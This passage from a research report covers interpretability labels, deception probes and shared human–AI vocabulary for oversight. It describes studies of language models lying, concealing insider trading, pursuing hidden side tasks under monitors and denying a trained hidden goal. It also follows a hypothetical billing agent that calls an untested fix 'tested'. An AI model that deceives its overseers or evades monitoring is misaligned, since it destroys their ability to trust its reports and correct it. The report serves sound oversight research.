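- **Paraphrases of real reasoning, with the same logic in different words.** These counted against the label if the response fell below 5% of that maximum.

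Gemini had up to ten attempts per feature, and none of the 248 features kept its label. Many of them responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse autoencoder might favour such phrases. Its training penalises it for using features, which in a simplified case means subtracting a fixed amount from every response and setting any response smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the word "wait" in a passage produces a response of 1 in one direction, while the reasoning, because it can take many forms, produces a response of 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. The two have the same total strength, measured as the sum of squares, because 1² = 100 × 0.1². If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the response to "wait" shrinks to 0.8 and the response to the reasoning disappears. They prove more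 generally that the remaining response to reasoning falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest, by amplifying each of the three top features in Gemma-3-12B while it answered difficult questions. If these features drove reasoning, one might expect amplifying them to improve its answers.

| Feature amplified | Mathematics questions correct | Science questions correct |
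|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The model never did better, but this is weaker evidence than the tests on new text because the researchers added twice the feature's normal maximum. Pushing even a real reasoning feature that far might disrupt the model.

The study shows that the usual way of finding these features doesn't justify the label. The models may still have an internal representation of reasoning, which could be spread over many features. The study's standard was also very strict, and some useful labels would probably fail a determined search for exceptions too.

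A similar intervention failed with features labelled as deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports on a game in which the model Llama 3.3 70B lied about which faction it belonged to. Researchers turned these features fully down and fully up, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and the model lied either way. The labels may be wrong, or they may correctly describe features that respond to deception as a subject. Such a feature would be active when a model reads a novel about a con artist but might be inactive when the model lies to its user.

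### What would make an internal state a belief

With a probe, researchers choose the label first, so they don't have to guess one afterwards. They collect examples of, say, true and false statements, record the model's internal activity on each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The label may still be wrong, because the classifier can learn any property that separates the two groups.

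The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested two earlier methods for reading truth from a model's activity and found that probes trained on simple statements often failed on the negations of those statements. A probe that detects truth should work on both. They also pointed out that other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth in most examples. High accuracy on those examples therefore can't show which property the probe detects.

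They don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. Some people argue that a system trained to predict text has no use for beliefs about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, so whether a model does this is a question for experiments. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

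- **Accuracy.** The state generally matches the truth on matters where the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks a statement as true, it marks the negation as false, and it treats logically related statements consistently.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state does this across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state when it produces its output.

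The requirement that the model use the information matters because a probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model does. A doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their hand, but the person doesn't rely on their bones to know their age. If a model never uses the state that a probe reads, an overseer can't learn from the probe what the model is acting on.

These requirements don't fully solve the problem of the human simulator, which reports what people would believe. A state that stands for "people would say this is true" could be coherent, work across subjects, influence the model's output and be accurate wherever people are right. Researchers could distinguish it from a belief only in cases where people are wrong, and they may not know the right answer in those cases either, as with the diamond in the vault.

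### How well lie detectors work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a simple probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on cases such as the model concealing insider trading. The probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

Researchers often train such probes on lies they told the model to tell, so the probes may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found features that were almost completely on under one kind of instruction and off under the other. These features distinguish the two conditions very well, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a model that lies without being told to.

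In tests on Gemma-2-27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders, which might be expected to separate deception from everything else, gave no clear improvement over probes that read the model's raw activity. On most sets of examples, the scores were the same or slightly lower.

The largest test so far is by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They avoid the question of whether a model intends to deceive and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if any of these is true:

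1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a program.
2. The model says it when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise, but denies it under pressure.
3. The model could have done well in its training only by absorbing it.

Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann's requirements, these rules set no conditions on the model's internal state, and they let researchers label many examples with little effort. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a collection of 163,016 conversations, nearly all labelled using evidence in the conversation or well-known facts.

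The researchers tested the resulting probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each step, a program added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's reading for the answer "No" with its reading for "Yes". The score below is the chance that the monitor rates a random step taken after the hidden task began as more suspicious than a random innocent step. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

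| Set of tasks | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes were only slightly better, but they cost far less to run. A second experiment matters more for questions about belief. Researchers trained only one of two models to have a particular hidden goal, and both models denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial was the lie. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

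Even at those rates, most alarms could be false. If an agent wrote 10,000 reports and lied in 100 of them, the probe would flag 94 lies and 297 honest reports, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. An engineer could check the 391 flagged reports instead of all 10,000, but shouldn't treat a flag as proof of a lie.

The probe might not help with the billing agent. The report is true in the agent's own sense of "tested", so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag it. Once the engineer has learned from a log that the report was false, the missing flag could be useful, because it would suggest an error or a concept mismatch instead of a lie.

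In practice, the probe might flag the report anyway. Suppose the conversation shows that the test environment failed, and the agent then writes that the fix is tested. This counts as a knowing falsehood under the first of the three rules, but only because whoever applies the rule uses "tested" in the human sense. A probe trained on many such labels could learn to flag whatever a human reader would find inconsistent with the evidence. It would then catch the false report but wrongly suggest that the agent had lied. The experiment with the two denials shows that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detect more than inconsistencies in the text, but not how they respond to a model that sincerely uses a word in its own way.

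### When the missing concept has no name

A label can only be as good as the human concepts available to write it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a concept is missing. It gives the example of a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. Moving closer to one pole has always meant moving away from the other. Then the traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. Both distances are good concepts, but the traveller can't explain the change without a third concept, depth.

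The method compares directions in a model's internal activity. Two directions, r and l, stand for concepts that people have named. A third, j, is an unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder. For each pair, the researchers calculate a similarity between −1 and 1, giving weight only to activity that affects the model's decision on the task. The three directions are frustrated if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

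where Z_rl is the similarity between the two named concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unnamed feature. For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so Z_rl is negative. Greater depth reduces both distances, so S_rj and S_lj are both negative and their product is positive. The signs differ, which suggests that something important is missing.

Frustration only means that the named concepts relate to the hidden one in a way people wouldn't expect from how the named concepts relate to each other. It isn't strictly a contradiction, because three quantities can all be weakly negatively correlated with one another, for example at −0.3 for each pair.

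Parisini and colleagues tested the idea on 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both are associated with strong feeling. One classifier had to explain its decisions using only positive and negative sentiment, while another could also use strength of feeling. The two sentiments were less frustrated in the second classifier. Frustration also fell when the researchers added a missing concept to a classifier that distinguishes gulls from terns. An ordinary measure of similarity, which ignores the task, showed no difference in either case.

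The evidence is weak. In both tests the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488), and the researchers already knew the missing concept, which they had chosen because it fitted the pattern. The method also can't identify the missing concept, only detect that one is missing.

Engineers overseeing an agent might expect its quick fixes to be less thoroughly checked. But if the agent often reuses code that an earlier job had already checked, its fixes can be both quick and thorough. A high frustration score between "quick" and "thorough" would give the engineers a reason to look for something they had no word for, in this case the reuse of checked code. Parisini and colleagues have not yet applied the method to large language models or to concepts such as "safe".

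### The evidence that neurons are understandable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

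Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons appear to mix jobs because they extended their original one. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

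He warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weight to give weak activity. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A label based on the strongest examples would be "Titanic" and would leave out the rest. Whether that matters depends on how much the weak activity affects the model.

Weak neuron activity seems to matter fairly little on average. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model, and its errors in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most automatic labels have done much worse,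 but random text is an easy comparison. The label "web development" would also distinguish Dart code from a random passage about cooking. An overseer needs to know how the neuron responds to near misses, such as projects with tests that never ran.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the claim about neurons and explains some of the bad labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The automatic label, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention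 John.

Shone and Dunlap's (2026) companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety. It found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

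Critics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each small piece of text to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

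Both sides can be right, because researchers may understand a model's parts and still not know what the model will do, as can happen to an engineer who understands every line of a large program. The 2026 findings make it more likely that researchers can describe those parts in human words, which counts against the fear that a model's internals are wholly alien. The findings are weaker evidence about whether the descriptions cover the right cases, or about how thousands of neurons combine when a model decides that a fix is ready to release.

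### What an overseer could decide from each kind of label

Today's labels are more useful as a reason to investigate a possible problem than as a reason to rule one out. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, but an overseer who assumes nothing is wrong because a feature is inactive may not check at all.

| Evidence | Decision it could support | Decision it couldn't support |
|---|---|---|
| An untested automatic label | Which features or passages to investigate first | Approving or blocking an action |
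| A label that has passed tests on new text and interventions | Which explanation of a known failure to pursue | Clearing a kind of case that nobody has tested |
| A probe for knowing falsehoods | Holding a report until someone checks the logs | Accepting a report because the probe is silent |
| A neuron chosen for what it detects | Filtering text cheaply when no trained classifier exists | Replacing a good trained classifier |
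| A high frustration score | Looking for a distinction that people have missed | Concluding what the missing concept is |

Suppose the billing company finds a feature labelled "code that has passed its tests" and wants to use it to approve releases. The engineers should first give the agent projects where test files exist but no test has run, and others where the tests ran and failed. If the feature is active in either case, the label is too inaccurate to use for approving releases. They should then suppress the feature while the agent writes its reports and see whether the agent stops calling fixes "tested". Even if both experiments support the label, the test log is still a better way to check whether code passed, so such labels will be most useful for words like "harmful", which can't be checked against a log.

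## Can people and models build a shared vocabulary?

People and models can build a shared vocabulary for some concepts, but nobody has yet shown that doing so prevents mistakes in oversight. Researchers have taught language models new words from examples, and chess grandmasters seem to have learned some ideas from a program that had no words for them. People and models can still mean different things by a new word, so people have to test it on the cases that matter to them.

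### Why existing words may not be enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words (neologisms) to communicate with AI. Some of these words would teach human concepts to models, and others would name machine concepts that people lack. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with a move in a game it won. The program may have recognised a pattern on the board that nobody had a name for.

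Hewitt and colleagues would give a machine concept a separate name even when it looks familiar. Researchers once used the name "sentiment neuron" for a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the network's version probably differs from theirs. If the billing agent's reports said "tested-M", the engineer would be less likely to assume that the tests had passed, at least until they got used to the label.

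A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. People would almost never need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" covers so much that it tells them little. Similarly, a list of every calculation in a network is too detailed to help anyone, while saying that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to predict its moves. Words between these extremes can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

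The paper's title claims more than the paper argues. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, given enough of them, and object mainly that long descriptions are hard to repeat and combine. "Tests exist but may not have run" describes the billing agent's concept in seven ordinary words. The engineer needs a reason to suspect that "tested" needs explaining, not a new word. New words matter more for concepts that can't be described briefly.

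### How to teach a model a new word

The method changes one small part of the model:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding (the numbers that represent it), often by copying that of an unrelated word.
2. Collect examples. Each contains a request that uses the new word, a response that fits its intended meaning and a response that doesn't.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the fitting response.
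4. Use the word in ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ~short answer".

When a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and adjusted only 4,096 numbers for each word. Let p be the probability that the model gives a response and p₀ its probability before training. Then, for each pair of responses, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

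g = log(p(fitting) / p₀(fitting))

u = log(p(unfitting) / p₀(unfitting))

loss = −log σ(β(g − u)) − log σ(βg)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.2 here, controls how sharply the loss responds. The first term shrinks as the fitting response becomes more likely relative to the unfitting one. The second shrinks as the fitting response itself becomes more likely, so training can't succeed just by making the unfitting response less likely.

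Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests to ensure that a response was a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never met the length limits in their test when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the request used the new word.

They trained a second word to make Gemma give varied responses, using sets of different answers from a stronger model. They then had Gemma repeatedly guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses, because 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied, and it found the number in far fewer guesses.

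The new word may simply have been a more effective instruction, since a model can have the concept of a 600-word text and still write 300 words. Neither result therefore shows that Gemma lacked a human concept.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to capture one of Gemma's own concepts. They had Gemma rate its own responses, then trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's ratings. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so the word did partly reflect how it judged responses. But the effect was small. On average, Gemma rated its "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

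### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught seven new words to a small version of Gemma and asked it what they meant. Although its training had included no definitions, the model described the wrong answers that one of the words had been trained to produce as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

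The model could invent such a description, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples each version of the prompt closed. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

| What the word should produce | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
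|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence responses | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long responses | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote each one by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Those answers could display the behaviour as well as describe it, and the researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes noticed this.

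A description can also pass the test without capturing the concept. The description for wrong answers instructed the model to avoid complete sentences and reply with, for example, a random word or string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers very reliably, but a person who used it to recognise wrong answers would miss a fluent, plausible one. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

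### Synonyms that only machines recognise

The researchers got the idea of testing descriptions by substitution from an unexpected result. They had trained a word to produce one-sentence responses and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions, "lack", looked like a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

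Hewitt and colleagues call a word a machine-only synonym if it changes a model's behaviour in the same way as the word it stands in for, even though people see no relation between the two. One example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's responses more flattering and closed 25% of the gap.

This is more direct evidence of a concept mismatch than a low similarity score, because the researchers changed one word and saw the model treat it as a request for brevity. But "a lack answer" isn't ordinary English, so it has no usual meaning to compare with the model's, and some people might guess that it means an answer lacking detail. The result doesn't show that Gemma misunderstands "lack" in normal sentences. Both models also come from Google, and researchers would have to repeat the test on current models to see whether they have similar synonyms.

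Machine-only synonyms can pass the substitution test because it checks whether a description works on the model, but not whether a person reads it the same way. Suppose the billing agent explains "tested" as "settled", and it labels the same fixes when the engineer substitutes that word. The explanation is accurate for the agent, but the engineer may still misread it. The engineer could check this by sorting some fixes using the agent's explanation and comparing the results with the agent's.

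When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about a new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes used invented terms such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

### When a new word helps

Ordinary instructions often work as well as a new word. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap and ordinary instructions closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, ordinary instructions did better, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the new word. Using both new words together weakened them, and the child-friendly one then closed only 23.4%.

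New words seem more useful for concepts that people can't easily describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to stand for responses that Gemini would consider more probable than a reference response. The word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. When the concept was short responses, which people can easily describe, the examples worked 92% of the time and the new word 74%.

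However, a model that follows a word as an instruction may not recognise what the word refers to. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) ran a pilot testing whether two small Qwen models could tell which texts showed a new word's concept, and whether they gave the same answer when two texts swapped places. Models taught a word only through requests like "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 set-ups. When the words were taught through questions, such as whether a text contained the concept or which of two texts had more of it, both models passed for every concept, although one of 18 training runs fell just short.

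For oversight, an agent must be able to judge whether a new word applies to its work. An agent that writes better tests when told to produce "~verified" code might still be unable to judge whether a finished fix is "~verified". The engineer would have to train and test the agent on judgements like those in its reports. The agent must also be able to write the word. The method in Hewitt and colleagues' follow-up only let the model read new words, but Africa and Holmes added a way for it to produce them.

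### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also try to learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that people might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who all hold or have held world championship titles.

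AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for directions in its internal activity that were stronger along the continuation it chose than along worse ones. They then applied two filters. Each concept had to be teachable, meaning that studying examples improved an earlier version of AlphaZero that had rarely found the right moves. It also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so we can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

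Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
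| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then moved it to that square. The weakness later justified sacrificing the queen, which players rarely do for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

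Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was so small. They add that the lessons may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied other puzzles from AlphaZero's games could have tested this, but the study had none. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played something else, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

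The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given names for the concepts. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts in words but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. People can therefore start to learn a machine concept before anyone has a word for it. An engineer could learn what the billing agent means by "tested" in a similar way. Given a set of fixes, including some whose tests never ran, the engineer would predict which ones the agent will call tested and then check what it says.

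### Repairing a difference during a task

People and models don't necessarily develop many shared words just by working together. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people each solved puzzles with an AI partner, and each pair developed only a small shared vocabulary for the pieces. The AI's descriptions were more detailed than the people's.

Subramonyam and colleagues propose a more deliberate process, which they call an Alignment Game. It starts when someone notices a sign that two collaborators understand a concept differently. One of them makes a "move" to find or repair the difference, the other responds, and they continue until the remaining difference no longer matters for the task. A move can change the information the two use, how they reason about it, or the interpretation they reach.

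One example is a system that writes quiz questions from a textbook. A teacher finds that the questions miss what is important. The system shows the signs of importance it has been using, such as how often a name appears. The teacher removes the unhelpful signs, asks what a student would need to understand to solve a new problem, and gives causes and effects more weight.

The billing engineer could ask the agent to list what it checks before it calls a fix "tested". If the list includes "test files exist" but not "tests ran", the engineer can add the missing condition and give a counterexample, such as a fix made while the test environment was down. The engineer can then ask the agent to classify several more fixes to see whether the correction worked.

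Nobody has yet tested the framework in an experiment. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion, and illustrated it with problems that users had reported in three existing systems. They acknowledge that a mismatch may not have caused those problems and that their proposed repairs may not be the best ones. They also say that the interpretation a system displays may not reflect what happens inside it. For example, the agent could list all the right conditions but apply different ones.

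The framework also depends on someone noticing a problem, which is easier to do in a bad quiz question than in a familiar word like "tested". Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that future systems could point out possible differences themselves. That would help when the system can detect a misunderstanding, but an agent wouldn't ask what "tested" means if nothing indicated that the person used the word differently.

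### Whether a new word only moves the problem

The main objection to all these methods is that people and models can misunderstand a new word or definition just as they misunderstood the old one. If the engineer defines "tested" as "the tests ran and passed", the agent may count tests that ran on an earlier version of the code. If the engineer adds "on the version for release", the two may disagree about whether a last-minute change to a settings file creates a new version. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an example helps only if the other side can interpret it.

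Training a word on examples doesn't avoid the objection, because any set of examples fits more than one meaning. Suppose every fix that illustrates "~verified" has test files and every counterexample has none. The model could learn that "~verified" means "has test files", which is the mistake the engineer wanted to correct. The counterexamples need to include fixes that have test files but whose tests never ran.

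Models can also keep an earlier interpretation of a word after being given a correct definition. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models handle new Korean words, reports that giving a model the right definition didn't override its existing analysis of how a familiar word was formed. This finding concerns a word's origin rather than its use, but it is a reason to check that a definition has changed how a model uses a word.

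Subramonyam and colleagues argue that people and models need only enough agreement for the task, because a small difference over a safety requirement can matter more than a large difference in what a word brings to mind. To decide on a release, the engineer and the agent must agree about whether the tests ran, on which version, and whether they passed, but they can disagree about whether "tested" also suggests careful work. The engineer can check those three facts in a log, so the two of them don't have to keep defining the terms in each definition.

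For a narrow decision like this, the reply is convincing, and the engineer can estimate how much disagreement might remain. If the agent classifies 300 varied fixes made while the test environment was down, and the engineer agrees with every classification, the two would probably disagree about fewer than 1% of such fixes. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of fixes.

The reply is weaker for a word like "harmful", which has to cover situations that nobody has listed. To judge that agreement is sufficient, an overseer must know which differences could change the decision, and they may not have thought of all of them. Agreement that was sufficient may also not stay that way, because training can change what a model uses a word for, as it did with o3's "watchers", and a difference that was harmless in one task can matter in the next. If the company has an engineer check every log at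 first and later wants to let the agent release fixes by itself, it should first retest how the agent uses "tested".

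## What would show that a misunderstanding caused oversight to fail?

Investigators would have to establish what the model used a word for, what the overseer took it to mean, what the overseer then decided, and that a correct reading would have led to a different decision. At least part of this evidence is missing for each of the main AI incidents of 2026, and other explanations fit most of them better. Aviation investigators have more experience with such questions, and in one of their cases good records brought them close to proof.

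### Two meanings of "33"

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The pilots had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at normal approach speed, but the plane descended at about 3,300 feet a minute.

The autopilot could follow either an angle or a vertical speed, and the pilots set both with the same knob and read them in the same small window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the accident, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". A label near the number showed which mode was active. If the captain entered the number as an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, the plane would have descended just as it did.

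The investigators started with a tree of possible causes rather than with this explanation, as described in the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). They repeatedly split the branches in two, separating cases in which the plane obeyed the pilots from cases in which it didn't, then intended commands from unintended ones, then pilots who knew the active mode from pilots who were wrong about it. They then removed the branches that the records ruled out.

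They couldn't look up the mode, because the flight recorders didn't store it and neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording. So they simulated the approach in both modes and compared the results with the recorded flight data:

- **Rate of descent.** In angle mode, even the steepest setting of 9.9 degrees would have produced only about 3,050 feet a minute. The plane reached about 3,300, and the autopilot normally keeps within 50 of its target.
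- **Easing off.** As the plane nears its target rate, the autopilot begins to raise the nose again. In vertical-speed mode, this should have happened 1,050 feet a minute before the target, at 3,300 − 1,050 = 2,250. In angle mode, it should have happened at about 1,965. The recorded figure was about 2,250.
- **No change of mode.** Switching modes during a turn jolts the controls. The data contain no such jolt from the start of the last turn onwards.

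The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode. They found it harder to establish what the captain believed. On the voice recording, he correctly converted the slope on the chart into 3.3 degrees, and neither pilot remarked on the steep descent. About 16 seconds before impact, he said they would have to watch the descent. The investigators inferred that he didn't know how fast the plane was descending, because otherwise he would have reacted at once.

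They also considered whether the pilots had chosen this rate of descent deliberately, but judged it highly improbable because the rate was almost three times the usual one for such a manoeuvre, nobody had announced it, and the pilots knew there was high ground below. A fault could have changed the number on its way to the autopilot, but operators had found only one such fault in 1.4 million hours of A320 flight. About once in every 100,000 hours, crews had reported mixing up the modes and not noticing for some time. On these rough figures, the mix-up was about 14 times as common as the fault.

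Even so, the Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty what happened. It considered two explanations "quite probable", and the records fit both. The captain may have thought the autopilot was in angle mode, or he may have known it was in vertical-speed mode and entered the number from his briefing without thinking about what it meant in that mode.

On Flight 148, the pilots acted on a sign that stood for something else in the machine. This was not a concept mismatch, since they knew what an angle and a vertical speed are. The crash also had other causes. For example, Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the pilots whatever they thought "33" meant.

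An easy remedy can be worthwhile when a misunderstanding is only probable, but a claim that the misunderstanding caused a particular failure needs stronger evidence. According to *Recommendations concerning the crew*, a chapter of the official report, the investigators approved a warning to airlines about confusing the two modes on 20 February 1992, a month after the crash. Later displays showed the vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

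### Four kinds of evidence

The same evidence would be needed if the billing agent reported an untested fix as "tested" and an engineer released it.

| What to establish | Flight 148 | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the sign stood for in the machine | Flight data and simulations | How the agent classifies many fixes, including some whose tests never ran |
| What the overseer took it to mean | The briefing, the voice recording and the lack of any reaction | A note that the engineer wrote before approving the fix |
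| What the overseer decided | To continue the descent | To release that version of the fix |
| What a correct reading would have changed | The captain would probably have stopped the descent | Engineers who know how the agent uses "tested" release fewer such fixes |

Evidence of how the engineer understood the report is the easiest of these to lose. After customers have received wrong bills, an engineer who barely glanced at the report may sincerely remember relying on the word "tested". The company could avoid this by having engineers write down, before each release, what they believe the tests showed.

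Nobody can observe the effect of a correct reading in a single case, however, because the engineer either knew what the agent meant or didn't. Researchers have to compare groups of people to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### An experiment with a glossary

Researchers could plant a known difference in meaning by training a model to call work "verified" whenever a check for it exists, even if nobody has run the check. Most people would take the word to mean that the work passed the check. The training should include questions about which pieces of work count as verified, because Africa and Holmes found that models taught a word only through requests usually can't judge what it applies to.

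The researchers would then confirm that the model had learned the intended meaning. The model should call new work "verified" if a check exists, keep calling it that after learning that the check never ran, and avoid the word if no check exists.

Next, the model writes reports on many jobs, including some jobs that are faulty and were never checked. Reviewers read each report and approve the work, reject it or ask for the log. The researchers give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a one-line glossary explaining that "verified" means a check exists but may not have run. Both groups read the same reports.

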